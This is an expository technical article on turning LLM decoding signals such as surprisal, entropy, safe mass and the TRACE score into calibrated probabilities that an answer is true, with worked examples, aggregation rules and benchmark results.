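# Calibrating decoder-level safety signals into probabilities of answer truthfulness

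## From decoding to a probability that an answer is true

A large language model writes an answer one small piece at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece. Some of these numbers tend to differ between true and false answers. Calibrating decoder-level safety signals means combining such numbers from an answer into one score, then using other answers already checked for truth to convert that score into a probability that the answer is true. The result is a statement such as "about 70% of answers with this score are true". A person or program can use it to decide whether to rely on the answer, look the matter up, or decline to answer.

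The wording of an answer is a poor guide to its truth. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong and all in the same day-and-month format as a correct answer.

### Tokens and decoding

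The pieces are tokens: whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens of thousands. Given the prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities sum to one. The probability of a whole answer $y$ with $T$ tokens is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

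$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Decoding turns these distributions into text. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding procedures, begins with greedy search, which takes the most probable token at every step. Greedy search takes little compute, but it can miss the most probable text. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy search picks A and produces a text with probability 0.30, but the best text starting with B has probability 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several candidate texts at each step.

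Sampling draws the next token at random instead. A temperature setting sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p. Both rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one, so a token's probability differs before and after the cut. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, top-k sampling with k = 2 raises the first to 0.625. Anyone who records signals during decoding has to choose which probability to keep.

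### Likely text and true text

$P(y \mid x)$ depends on the answer's length, so it can't be read as the probability that the answer is true. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give a product of 0.60, and a hundred such tokens give 0.006, but a long answer is not a hundred times less likely to be true than a short one.

A true answer also has many wordings, which share the probability among them. Asked for the capital of France, a model may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence (*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025). In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) showed how this distorts a choice between options. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but "Canada" came out ahead when the researchers replaced "USA" with the rarer "U.S. of A."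 *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the effect by subtracting the probability of each option's listed wording from the total probability of all its synonyms, then adding up the differences. According to the paper, the competition cannot change the model's choice as long as the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two.

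One remedy is to count different wordings of the same answer together. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many answers to each question, had a strong language model reduce each one to its core ("Paris"), and used the share of the most common core as the confidence. For base models, which are trained only to predict the next token of text, this confidence was close to the actual accuracy when the models answered in a word or a sentence. They attribute this to the training objective. If a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning but is right only 60% of the time in such cases, it could lower its training loss by shifting probability away from that meaning, and training should already have made such an easy correction. Confidence no longer matched accuracy after instruction tuning by reinforcement learning, or when models reasoned step by step before answering, which are the usual conditions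 of use today. The method also needs many samples per question, whereas decoder signals come from the one answer already written.

Merging synonyms does not help with falsehoods that people often write. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely under the model's training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only "You smash a mirror", which is uninformative but true. The largest GPT-3 model of the time answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, which is false, because it was better at imitating its training text.

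Kalai and colleagues show that even a model trained on error-free text would generate errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) argues against reading token probabilities as probabilities of facts. It distinguishes how often people write something, how often a model should give it as a response, and how often it happens. If a coin lands heads more often than tails, the most accurate prediction is heads every time, so a model meant to give correct responses should put all its probability on "heads", however slight the bias. Written text is also skewed, and language models lean towards calling bananas green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. On this view, a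 token probability can exceed the chance of being right without being miscalibrated, because it was never meant to match that chance. Wagner and Abend would have the model state its probability in the answer, though they grant that such statements are often poorly calibrated at present.

Their argument against taking the number at face value is persuasive, but token probabilities can still serve as evidence if labelled answers are used to measure how strong that evidence is. The relation between token probabilities and truth can be indirect. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) observe that in worked solutions to mathematics problems, the tokens of the final answer can be highly probable given faulty reasoning, while the improbable tokens that hint at the fault appear earlier in the text.

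### The pipeline and its notation

During decoding, a program records a numerical signal $s_t$ at each token or reasoning step. A formula called the aggregation rule turns the signals $s_1, \dots, s_T$ into one risk score $r$ for the answer. An answer key, a person or a judge model supplies the truth label $z$, with $z = 1$ for a true answer and $z = 0$ for a false one. One then uses a calibration set of labelled answers to fit a calibration map $q$, a function that takes a score and returns an estimate of $P(z = 1 \mid r)$, the share of true answers among those with score $r$. Finally, one tests the map on labelled answers that were not used to fit it.

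In an invented example, a model gives the three tokens of its answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The signal here is surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of each chosen token's probability, so its values are 0.11, 0.22 and 1.61. With averaging as the aggregation rule, the score $r$ is about 0.65. If 70% of calibration answers with scores near 0.65 were true, the map returns a probability of 0.7.

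Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026) build a system of this kind in *TRACE*. It records surprisal and a measure of how spread out the alternatives were, then combines them into a risk score without using labels. A version called TRACE+ then uses a held-out set of labelled answers to learn how to convert features of the same record into probabilities. The label-free version also uses a fixed formula to convert its risk score into a number between 0 and 1, but Xu and colleagues warn against treating that number as a calibrated probability.

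Here a higher $r$ always means more risk, so the estimated probability of truth should fall as $r$ rises. Many papers use confidence scores, which fall as risk rises, and changing the sign converts one into the other. The names papers give their scores don't always indicate the direction correctly. For example, *Truth-Aware Decoding* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2025) proposes a signal called safe mass, the share of next-token probability on tokens that a checker allows, and calls it a "risk score" although a high value is meant to be reassuring. The corresponding $r$ is one minus the safe mass.

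Scores differ in scale as well as direction. *TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library with more than 30 methods for predicting whether an answer is true. Some of these methods return values between 0 and 1, while others can return any negative number. The library's calibration tools include isotonic regression, which fits a monotone step function to labelled answers, and min-max normalization, which rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. Both put scores on a common scale, but only isotonic regression, which uses labels, gives any reason to expect that 70% of the answers scored 0.7 are true.

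### Perfect calibration

The standard definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, who wrote it for classifiers: among 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be correct. For answers and their truth labels, the calibration map is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(z = 1 \mid q(r) = p) = p \quad \text{for every value } p \text{ that the map returns.}$$

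The condition applies to groups of answers, since any single answer is either true or false. If it holds, four fifths of the answers with an estimate of 0.8 are true. It also applies to a particular population of questions, so a map that satisfies it on trivia may fail it on arithmetic. Finite data cannot confirm the condition exactly at every $p$, so testers sort answers into bins of similar estimates and compare each bin's average estimate with its accuracy. The expected calibration error summarizes these gaps in one number.

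A perfectly calibrated estimate can still fail to separate true answers from false ones. In the main experiment of Xu and colleagues, the model got 86 of 817 TruthfulQA questions right. A map that assigned 0.105 to every answer would be perfectly calibrated on them but would not help identify the 86 correct ones. Conversely, a map that assigned 0.2 to every true answer and 0.1 to every false one would rank them perfectly but be badly calibrated. Ranking therefore needs a separate measure, usually AUROC, which is the chance that a random true answer gets a higher confidence score than a random false one.

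### Separate answers for fitting and testing

A calibration map fits the noise in its calibration set, so testing it on the same answers can make it look better calibrated than it is. Suppose 70% of the answers in a group with similar scores are true in the long run, and the calibration set contains five answers from this group. All five will be true about one time in six, and the map will then return 1.0 for the group. This estimate matches the accuracy on those five answers exactly but is 30 percentage points too high for new ones. Guo and colleagues therefore require a held-out set for fitting the map, and they assume that it comes from the same distribution as the test data. Any other choice that could benefit from seeing the test labels, such as the weights in an aggregation rule, should also be made without them. Xu and colleagues use one setting of their label-free score for all tasks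 and models, and average their results over 20 random splits into calibration and test answers.

The labelled answers mostly come from public benchmarks. Four of them recur in the experiments:

- TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health and law, written to draw out common misconceptions.
- TriviaQA, which Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, compiled, has about 95,000 question-answer pairs by trivia enthusiasts, with documents that support the answers.
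- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, has 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps.
- SVAMP, from Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, has 1,000 one-unknown arithmetic word problems at the level of grade four or below.

The make-up of a benchmark can undermine the separation between calibration and test sets. According to *MMTM* (2022), experts produced the 1,000 SVAMP problems by varying 100 originals. In one family of variants, Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5, and one gives the other 3; only the question or the direction of the gift changes. A random split can put one variant in the calibration set and another in the test set, which makes the test easier than new problems would be. Keeping each family in one set would avoid this.

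Labelling rules also differ. Lin and colleagues count "No comment" and "I don't know" as truthful because they assert nothing false. A calibration map fitted to such labels estimates the probability that an answer contains no falsehood, which is a weaker property than being correct.

### Three meanings of "safe"

An output can be called safe because a checker allows it, because it is true, or because it does no harm. Alpay and Alakkad use the first sense. Their oracle marks each possible next token as safe or unsafe, given the text so far. Wang and colleagues list improving safety and reducing hallucination as separate aims of decoding methods, and Wagner and Abend name truthfulness alongside avoiding harm.

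A checker can approve false claims. The fact-checking component that Alpay and Alakkad specify blocks a claim only when it conflicts with facts retrieved from a knowledge base, so it would approve a false birth date for someone missing from the knowledge base. A checker can also reject true claims, and Alpay and Alakkad prove that if the oracle rejects even one true continuation, there is a true answer that their decoder cannot produce.

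True text, such as accurate instructions for making a poison, can be dangerous. A checker can also block harmless text, as one that checks claims against an atlas would if a line of fiction put Paris on the coast.

From here on, the goal is to estimate the probability that an answer is true, and a "safety signal" is a number that may help predict whether it is. The word "safe" keeps the checker's meaning only in the term "safe mass", which Alpay and Alakkad define by what the oracle allows. Harm is a separate subject, and a high estimated probability that an answer is true is not evidence that it is harmless.

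## Safe mass: probability on the tokens a checker allows

Unlike most decoder signals, safe mass depends on a checker as well as the model, so the same model writing the same sentence can have a high safe mass under one checker and a low one under another. Alpay and Alakkad define safe mass as part of Truth-Aware Decoding, a procedure that tests every candidate token against a knowledge base before the decoder may append it.

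### Truth-Aware Decoding step by step

The procedure needs a vocabulary $V$, the model's next-token probabilities $P$, a knowledge base $\mathcal{K}$ and an oracle $O$. Given the text so far, $x_{1:t-1}$, and a candidate token $w$, the oracle returns true or false. Step $t$ then runs as follows:

1. The decoder puts every token in the vocabulary to the oracle and collects the allowed ones in a set, $S_t = \{w \in V : O(x_{1:t-1}, w) = \text{true}\}$.
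2. If $S_t$ is empty, decoding stops.
3. Otherwise, the decoder appends the most probable token in $S_t$ and moves on to the next step, up to a length limit.

This is greedy search over a reduced vocabulary. In Alpay and Alakkad's design, the oracle combines three checkers. One compares claims with stored facts, one examines mathematical steps, and one looks for conflicts with earlier text. A token enters $S_t$ only if all three accept it, so adding a checker can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

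In this notation, the safe mass at step $t$ is

$$\pi_t = \sum_{w \in S_t} P(w \mid x_{1:t-1})$$

Safe mass ranges from 0, when the oracle bars every token to which the model gives any probability, to 1, when it bars none of them.

Checking a whole vocabulary is slow. For 50,000 tokens, 128 steps and 40 microseconds per check, Alpay and Alakkad estimate 256 seconds per answer. Their estimate falls to about 7.7 seconds if the decoder can rule out 88% of the tokens without a check and process the rest in batches. If only the safe mass is needed, checking only the most probable tokens can save more time. If the checked tokens hold 99.9% of the probability, the result is off by at most 0.001.

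In a second version of the procedure, the decoder retrieves documents when $\pi_t$ falls below a threshold $\tau$ or when $S_t$ is empty. It then updates the oracle with these documents and retries the step. If this brings no improvement, the system abstains.

The algorithm does not show the retrieved documents to the model, so they change only the oracle's verdicts. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5 and the model assigns probability 0.6 to the year 1912, which the oracle bars, so $\pi_t$ is 0.4. If the documents support 1912, the oracle allows it and $\pi_t$ rises to 1, but if they refute it, $\pi_t$ stays at 0.4. Alpay and Alakkad do not define "no improvement", but if it means that $\pi_t$ has not risen, the system abstains when the documents refute 1912, even if the correct year is the most probable allowed token.

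### A four-token example

Alpay and Alakkad illustrate one step with a vocabulary of four tokens, a, b, c and d, with probabilities 0.42, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.10. The oracle bars d, so the allowed set is {a, b, c} and the safe mass is 0.42 + 0.28 + 0.20 = 0.90. The decoder picks a, as plain greedy search would have.

They also compute the safe entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the allowed tokens. Dividing the three probabilities by 0.90 gives 0.467, 0.311 and 0.222, and the entropy of these values is

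$$-(0.467 \ln 0.467 + 0.311 \ln 0.311 + 0.222 \ln 0.222) \approx 1.05 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms. Alpay and Alakkad print 0.99. Their formal definition leads to yet another value, because it weights each logarithm by the original probability instead of the rescaled one. This multiplies the result by 0.90 and gives about 0.95. The printed figure matches neither formula. The slip does not affect the safe mass, but anyone who implements safe entropy has to choose a formula, and the rescaled one is what Alpay and Alakkad use in their proofs.

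At the next step of the example, the knowledge base requires b to follow a, so b is the only allowed token and the safe entropy is 0. The safe mass is the probability the model gives to b, which the example does not specify. If it were 0.05, the safe entropy would still be 0, even though the oracle would exclude 95% of the model's probability. A low safe entropy therefore does not show that the safe mass is high.

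### Sound and complete oracles

An oracle is sound if no token it allows leads from a text in $\mathcal{K}$ to a text outside $\mathcal{K}$. It is complete if it allows every token that continues a true text truthfully. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since an oracle that allows nothing is sound and one that allows everything is complete.

In their consistency theorem, Alpay and Alakkad prove that with a sound oracle, every text the decoder produces lies in $\mathcal{K}$ if the empty text does. The proof is by induction, since decoding starts inside $\mathcal{K}$ and no allowed token leads out of it. They also write the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, where $\mathcal{K}$ is a set of token sequences. In their demonstration, $\mathcal{K}$ contains every sequence without the token "filler", and the decoder writes "fact fact fact". The theorem holds for any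 such set, even one full of falsehoods, so it guarantees truth only if every text in $\mathcal{K}$ is true. For open-ended questions, nobody can supply a set that contains only true texts and is large enough to be useful.

A second theorem assumes that the oracle is also complete. Under that assumption, the decoder's output is at least as probable as any true text that differs from it, measured up to and including the first token where the two differ. There is no guarantee after that token, so the true text may be more probable as a whole, as can happen with any greedy search.

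Oracles that are both sound and complete do exist for formal grammars. Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, verify one in Lean. Their checker allows exactly the tokens that leave some way to continue the text into a valid output. In a grammar for sums, it bars a closing parenthesis after "1" but allows one after "(1". Even grammar checkers are easy to get wrong, and while writing the proof, Bhat and colleagues found that the published version of the algorithm could let an output end partway through a symbol. Their proof assumes that extra whitespace never changes the meaning, which may not hold in languages such as Python.

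Viability is harder to judge when a rule concerns meaning. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the task of writing a sum of odd numbers with an even total. After "1+2", the checker must bar a second plus sign, because that would leave the even number 2 in the sum. But it must allow another 2, because "1+221" is a correct answer. A checker that treated "1+2" as finished would wrongly reject that prefix. No algorithm can always decide whether a valid completion exists under rules of this kind, so *ChopChop* relies on approximations. The same difficulty arises in prose. "Sydney is the capital of" can be completed truthfully with "New South Wales", even though it looks like the start of a common mistake.

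When an incomplete oracle blocks a true answer, the decoder may write something worse in its place. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario et al., 2026) describes a TypeScript checker that did not support calls to functions defined later in the program, although the language allows them. In one task, a model without the checker called a function named isPalindrome and defined it further down. In the constrained run, the model had already written "is" when the checker blocked the rest of the name, so it completed the name as "isNaN", an existing function that tests for something else. The program satisfied all type rules but did not do its job. Similarly, if a factual checker blocks the right surname after "John", the decoder could write about a different person named John.

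On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, this checker lowered the share of programs that passed all tests from 82.3% to 72.3% for the strongest model at the lowest temperature. Biagiola and colleagues then varied completeness using a syntax checker for TOML, a configuration file format. The complete checker improved results by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. Removing features from the complete checker cut performance by up to 97%.

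### From average safe mass to a probability

To get one number per answer, Alpay and Alakkad average the safe mass over its $T$ tokens, $\bar{\pi} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \pi_t$. They then propose a logistic map,

$$P(\text{true} \mid \bar{\pi}) \approx \sigma(a + b\bar{\pi}), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}},$$

with coefficients $a$ and $b$ fitted on labelled answers. Safe mass is a confidence score, so the risk score here is $r = 1 - \bar{\pi}$. Alpay and Alakkad's own later formula for risk also uses $1 - \pi$.

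They do not report values for $a$ and $b$. The following table uses the invented values $a = -6$ and $b = 8$ to show how the map works:

| Average safe mass | Risk score | Estimated probability of truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

With these coefficients, an answer gets a probability of only 0.88 even if the oracle allowed every token. This is a useful property of a fitted map, because some of these answers will be false.

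Alpay and Alakkad give an AUROC of 0.91 for safe mass, among numerical examples that they say "emulate" truthfulness benchmarks such as TruthfulQA. They suppose that an ordinary decoder answers 720 of 1,000 prompts correctly, with an average safe mass of 0.62, and that Truth-Aware Decoding answers 890 correctly, with an average of 0.87. They name no dataset, model or working oracle behind these numbers, and they report no calibration error. The 0.91 illustrates the method and does not test it, although their abstract says that the case studies "confirm" a reduction in hallucinations. Even a measured AUROC of 0.91 would not test the map from safe mass to probability, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers.

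Without data, even the sign of $b$ is uncertain. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, derive what happens to a correct answer when a decoder removes barred tokens, rescales the remaining probabilities and samples from them. If the checker allows the correct answer, its probability is divided by the product of the safe masses along it. (Nguyen and colleagues call this condition soundness, but it corresponds to completeness in Alpay and Alakkad's terms.)

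Suppose a model gives the correct one-token answer a probability of 0.3 on each of two questions. On the first, the oracle bars nothing, so the safe mass is 1 and the decoder samples the correct answer 30% of the time. On the second, the oracle bars wrong answers with a total probability of 0.6, so the safe mass is 0.4 and the chance of a correct answer rises to 0.3/0.4, or 75%. The answer with the lower safe mass is more likely to be true because the oracle has removed most of the probability on wrong answers. But low safe mass can also accompany less reliable answers, since a model that puts most of its probability on falsehoods probably has little information about the subject, and its remaining candidates may be poor too. Determining which effect is larger for a given model and oracle requires labelled answers.

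The closest measurements come from checkers that enforce a format. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call the same quantity feasible mass. They had six models solve 500 mathematics problems and write the solutions in JSON, a structured data format that starts with a brace. Feasible mass was often very low at the start, where a model would normally write words such as "The answer is". Such a low value reflects an unexpected format and is weak evidence of whether the model can solve the problem. Enforcing the format can still reduce accuracy, because each forced token leads the model into text that it would rarely have written. With the same prompt, enforcement lowered accuracy by 9 to 28 percentage points.

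When Reddy and colleagues then let the models write a free draft before converting it to JSON, both feasible mass and accuracy rose. Across drafts, the sum of the logarithms of feasible mass had a correlation of 0.71 with correctness. In this setting, then, higher feasible mass tended to accompany correct answers, as Alpay and Alakkad assume.

However, models with similar feasible mass can differ widely in accuracy. A 1-billion-parameter model reached a feasible mass of 0.82 with drafts and solved 12.6% of the problems, while a 14-billion-parameter model had a feasible mass of 0.79 without drafts and solved 46.0%. A single calibration map for both models would have to give the weaker model's answers the higher probability. Feasible mass was also less accurate than majority vote for choosing among answers. When Reddy and colleagues used it to choose among five drafts, two models were right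 47.0% and 35.2% of the time, compared with 50.0% and 39.4% with majority vote.

In a multiple-choice test, every option counts as allowed but only one is correct, so probability on the allowed tokens can rise while accuracy falls. In an earlier study, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, listing the options in the prompt moved probability onto them but substantially lowered the accuracy of two models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie.

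### Hard cases

Averaging safe mass over an answer can hide its risky tokens, because a factual checker bars nothing at most positions in a sentence. Suppose 18 tokens of a 20-token answer are articles, punctuation and words from the question, each with a safe mass of 1. The other two form a date, where the checker bars most of the probability, so each has a safe mass of 0.2. The average is 0.92. A one-token answer with a safe mass of 0.90 would look riskier, although the checker bars much less of the probability there. Padding an answer with harmless words would push the average closer to 1. The abstaining version of the decoder avoids this problem by comparing each token's safe mass $\pi_t$ with the threshold separately. Other aggregation rules, such as taking the minimum, also avoid it.

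**A false sentence built from allowed tokens.** A checker that bars only tokens with no true continuation would allow "Australia" after "Sydney is the capital of", because the sentence could go on "according to a common mistake". Almost any false statement in English can be made true by a continuation of this kind, so the safe mass would stay near 1 at every step. The checker could bar only the token that ends the text. The grammar checker of Bhat and colleagues does control this token, and allows it only when the output is valid as it stands. Truth-Aware Decoding has a length limit instead, and if decoding reaches it right after "Australia", the output is a false sentence even though the oracle allowed every token. A stricter checker that barred "Australia" would catch the error but also block some true sentences.

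When a true claim is missing from the knowledge base, the safe mass depends on how the oracle treats claims it can neither confirm nor refute. Suppose the knowledge base lacks a minor painter's year of birth and the model gives the correct year a probability of 0.8. An oracle that bars only contradictions allows every year, so the safe mass is 1 whether the model writes the correct year or a wrong one. An oracle that requires support bars every year, so the safe mass drops sharply even though the model would probably have written the correct year. Alpay and Alakkad's mathematical checker can also return "unknown", but the oracle in their definition of safe mass has only two verdicts, so a program has to convert each "unknown" into one of them. Retrieval helps if it finds the missing fact.

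If the oracle bars a token with a probability of 0.001, the safe mass is 0.999 and the greedy choice stays the same. This is usually harmless. But suppose the model gives 0.97 to a wrong year and 0.001 to the correct one, and an error in the knowledge base makes the oracle bar only the correct year. The answer is now certain to be false, but its safe mass at this step is still 0.999. A calibration map whose only input is safe mass must give this answer the same probability of truth as an answer about a well-documented fact with the same safe mass.

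## Token-level signals and how they are combined

Several signals come directly from the model's next-token probabilities and, unlike safe mass, need no checker. A program can record them while the model writes, with almost no extra computation. Combining them into one score per answer is harder, because a formula that works for a one-line answer can fail on a page of reasoning.

### Signals that need no checker

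Let $p_t$ be the probability that the model assigned to the token it generated at position $t$. The token's surprisal is $s_t = -\ln p_t$.

Entropy measures the same spread as safe entropy, but over the whole vocabulary $V$ instead of the allowed tokens:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} P(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \ln P(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Surprisal and entropy can disagree. Suppose sampling picks a token with probability 0.2, so its surprisal is 1.61 nats. If one other token had the remaining 0.8, that token was four times as likely as the sampled one, and the entropy is 0.50 nats. If the remaining 0.8 was split evenly among 800 other tokens, no token had a high probability, and the entropy is 5.85 nats.

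The margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities, which is 0.6 in the first case and about 0.2 in the second. When the margin is small, the top two tokens may be synonyms, in which case the choice between them doesn't affect whether the answer is true.

First-token confidence uses only one position. Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows*, skip punctuation and openings such as "Answer:" to find the first token with content. They take the 100 most probable tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities to sum to one, compute the entropy $H$ of the result, and define

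$$\varphi = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

If ten names are equally likely and nothing else is likely, $\varphi$ is 0.5. The idea is that the first token of a short factual answer often determines which person or place it names, so uncertainty about the answer should already be visible at that token.

Gabriel and Wang tested first-token confidence on two sets of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its AUROC averaged 0.820 over the six combinations. Sampling ten more answers and counting how many agree in meaning with the first averaged 0.793 and took about eleven times as much computation to generate the answers. The difference was statistically significant in three of the six combinations, so Gabriel and Wang conclude only that first-token confidence matches the sampling method. They also warn that it will miss false answers when the model is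 confident in the first token.

How well the signal works depends on how answers begin. If an answer opens with "The", its first token contains little information about what follows. Xu and colleagues tested the probability of the first generated token, whatever it was, and found an AUROC of 0.806 on TriviaQA but 0.580 on MLQA, a multilingual question-answering set.

These signals need different amounts of access to the model. Surprisal needs only the probability of the chosen token, the margin needs the top two probabilities, and first-token confidence needs the top 100. Exact entropy needs the whole distribution, which anyone who runs an open model can read out. Commercial interfaces return less, and most provide at most log-probabilities with the text, according to *Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026). In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*,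 Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) obtained token probabilities for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and estimated entropy from the most probable tokens at each position. This works well when a few tokens hold nearly all the probability, but badly in a case like the one with 800 alternatives. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and providers can return less for newer ones, so it is worth checking the interface before choosing a signal.

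### Aggregation rules

For an answer of $T$ tokens, the common rules are:

- **Sum of surprisals:** $\sum_t s_t$, which equals $-\ln \prod_t p_t$. Its negative is the total log-likelihood.
- **Arithmetic mean:** $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t$.
- **Geometric mean:** $\left(\prod_t p_t\right)^{1/T}$, which equals $e^{-\bar{s}}$, where $\bar{s}$ is the mean surprisal.
- **Minimum:** $\min_t p_t$.
- **Worst window:** $\max_b \frac{1}{w}\sum_{t=b}^{b+w-1} s_t$, the highest average surprisal in any $w$ consecutive tokens.
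- **Position-weighted average:** $\sum_t w_t s_t / \sum_t w_t$, with weights $w_t$ that depend on the token's place in the answer.

The last two rules work equally well with entropy in place of surprisal. Some scores with different names rank answers identically. For example, perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean, so perplexity, the geometric mean and the mean surprisal all give the same order of risk and the same AUROC.

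The rule for combining token probabilities can change which answer ranks higher. For example, answer A might have ten tokens with a probability of 0.90 each, while answer B has nine tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.20. In the last two rows of the table, each token has half the weight of the one before it.

| Rule | A | B | Riskier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 0.900 | 0.911 | A |
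| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.900 | 0.844 | B |
| Minimum probability | 0.90 | 0.20 | B |
| Product of probabilities | 0.349 | 0.183 | B |
| Sum of surprisals | 1.05 | 1.70 | B |
| Worst window of four tokens | 0.11 | 0.41 | B |
| Position-weighted surprisal, weak token first | 0.11 | 0.81 | B |
| Position-weighted surprisal, weak token last | 0.11 | 0.01 | A |

The arithmetic mean is higher for B because its nine strong tokens each have a probability 0.09 higher than A's, a total gain of 0.81, while its weak token is 0.70 lower. The geometric mean is higher for A because it averages logarithms, which drop sharply at small probabilities. If early tokens get more weight, either A or B can rank higher, depending on where the weak token appears.

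None of these rules is correct in general. B is probably the safer answer if its weak token is a choice between "began" and "started", but probably the riskier one if that token is the last digit of a year. The product also depends on length. If A had 20 tokens at 0.90 instead of ten, its product would fall to 0.122, below B's, but its geometric mean and minimum would not change.

### Local peaks

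As with safe mass, an average can hide a single bad token. Xu and colleagues sorted about 1,900 answers into three groups by average token risk, then split each group by how far an answer's riskiest stretch rose above the average. In the group with the lowest average risk, 22% of answers with small peaks were wrong, compared with 55% of those with large peaks.

Part of this gap could come from the averages, which were slightly higher in the large-peak half (0.090 against 0.064). But in the group with the highest average risk, the large-peak half had a lower average and still more errors (90% against 85%). The average alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.774, and adding peak height raised this to 0.808.

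Their label-free score, TRACE, therefore adds up three terms:

$$R = 0.40\,D + 0.40\,M + 0.20\,L$$

$D$ is an average of entropy that gives early tokens more weight, and $M$ is the entropy of the most uncertain window of four tokens. $L$ is the sum of surprisals divided by $T^{1/4}$, so it lies between the plain sum and the mean.

Xu and colleagues compared TRACE with 19 other scores on four tasks, using answers from the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The other scores included likelihoods, entropies, trends along the text, comparisons between several beam-search candidates, and likelihoods that weight tokens by their importance to the meaning. The table shows the AUROC of some of them.

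| Score | MLQA | SVAMP | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 0.692 | 0.782 | 0.774 | 0.615 | 0.716 |
| Minimum probability | 0.741 | 0.745 | 0.795 | 0.585 | 0.717 |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.694 | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.619 | 0.719 |
| Windowed entropy | 0.753 | 0.817 | 0.822 | 0.625 | 0.754 |
| Total log-likelihood | 0.812 | 0.791 | 0.811 | 0.619 | 0.758 |
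| TRACE | 0.786 | 0.825 | 0.835 | 0.641 | 0.772 |
| TRACE+ | 0.803 | 0.864 | 0.847 | 0.654 | 0.792 |

Total log-likelihood had the highest average AUROC of the 19 baselines, at 0.758. TRACE+ reached 0.792, but it learns how to weigh its features from labelled answers, whereas most of the baselines are fixed formulas. It is fairer to compare total log-likelihood with TRACE, which uses no labels and scored 0.014 higher. TRACE+ had the highest AUROC only on TriviaQA. A beam-search score was highest on SVAMP, at 0.887, and a meaning-weighted score was highest on TruthfulQA, at 0.661. The advantage of TRACE+ is that it was the only method to come close to the best score on every task.

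The three terms of TRACE perform similarly alone, with average AUROCs of 0.751, 0.754 and 0.758, so most of the benefit comes from adding them. To test whether position matters, Xu and colleagues rearranged the risk values within the answer, and the AUROC fell from 0.772 to 0.755. The sum in $L$ does not depend on order, so this drop must come from the other two terms.

Qiao and colleagues rely on a single weak spot. Their score, Lowest Span Confidence, averages the token probabilities within each word, averages the results over each pair of neighbouring words, and keeps the lowest pair. If $q_k$ is the average for word $k$, the risk score is

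$$r = -\ln \min_k \frac{q_k + q_{k+1}}{2}$$

If every token in answers A and B were a word, A's risk would be 0.11. B's weakest pair has probabilities of 0.20 and 0.99, and averaging them would give a risk of 0.52. The minimum rule would give B a risk of 1.61. Averaging over a pair is meant to reduce the effect of one rare but correct name while still giving a high risk to two low-probability words in a row.

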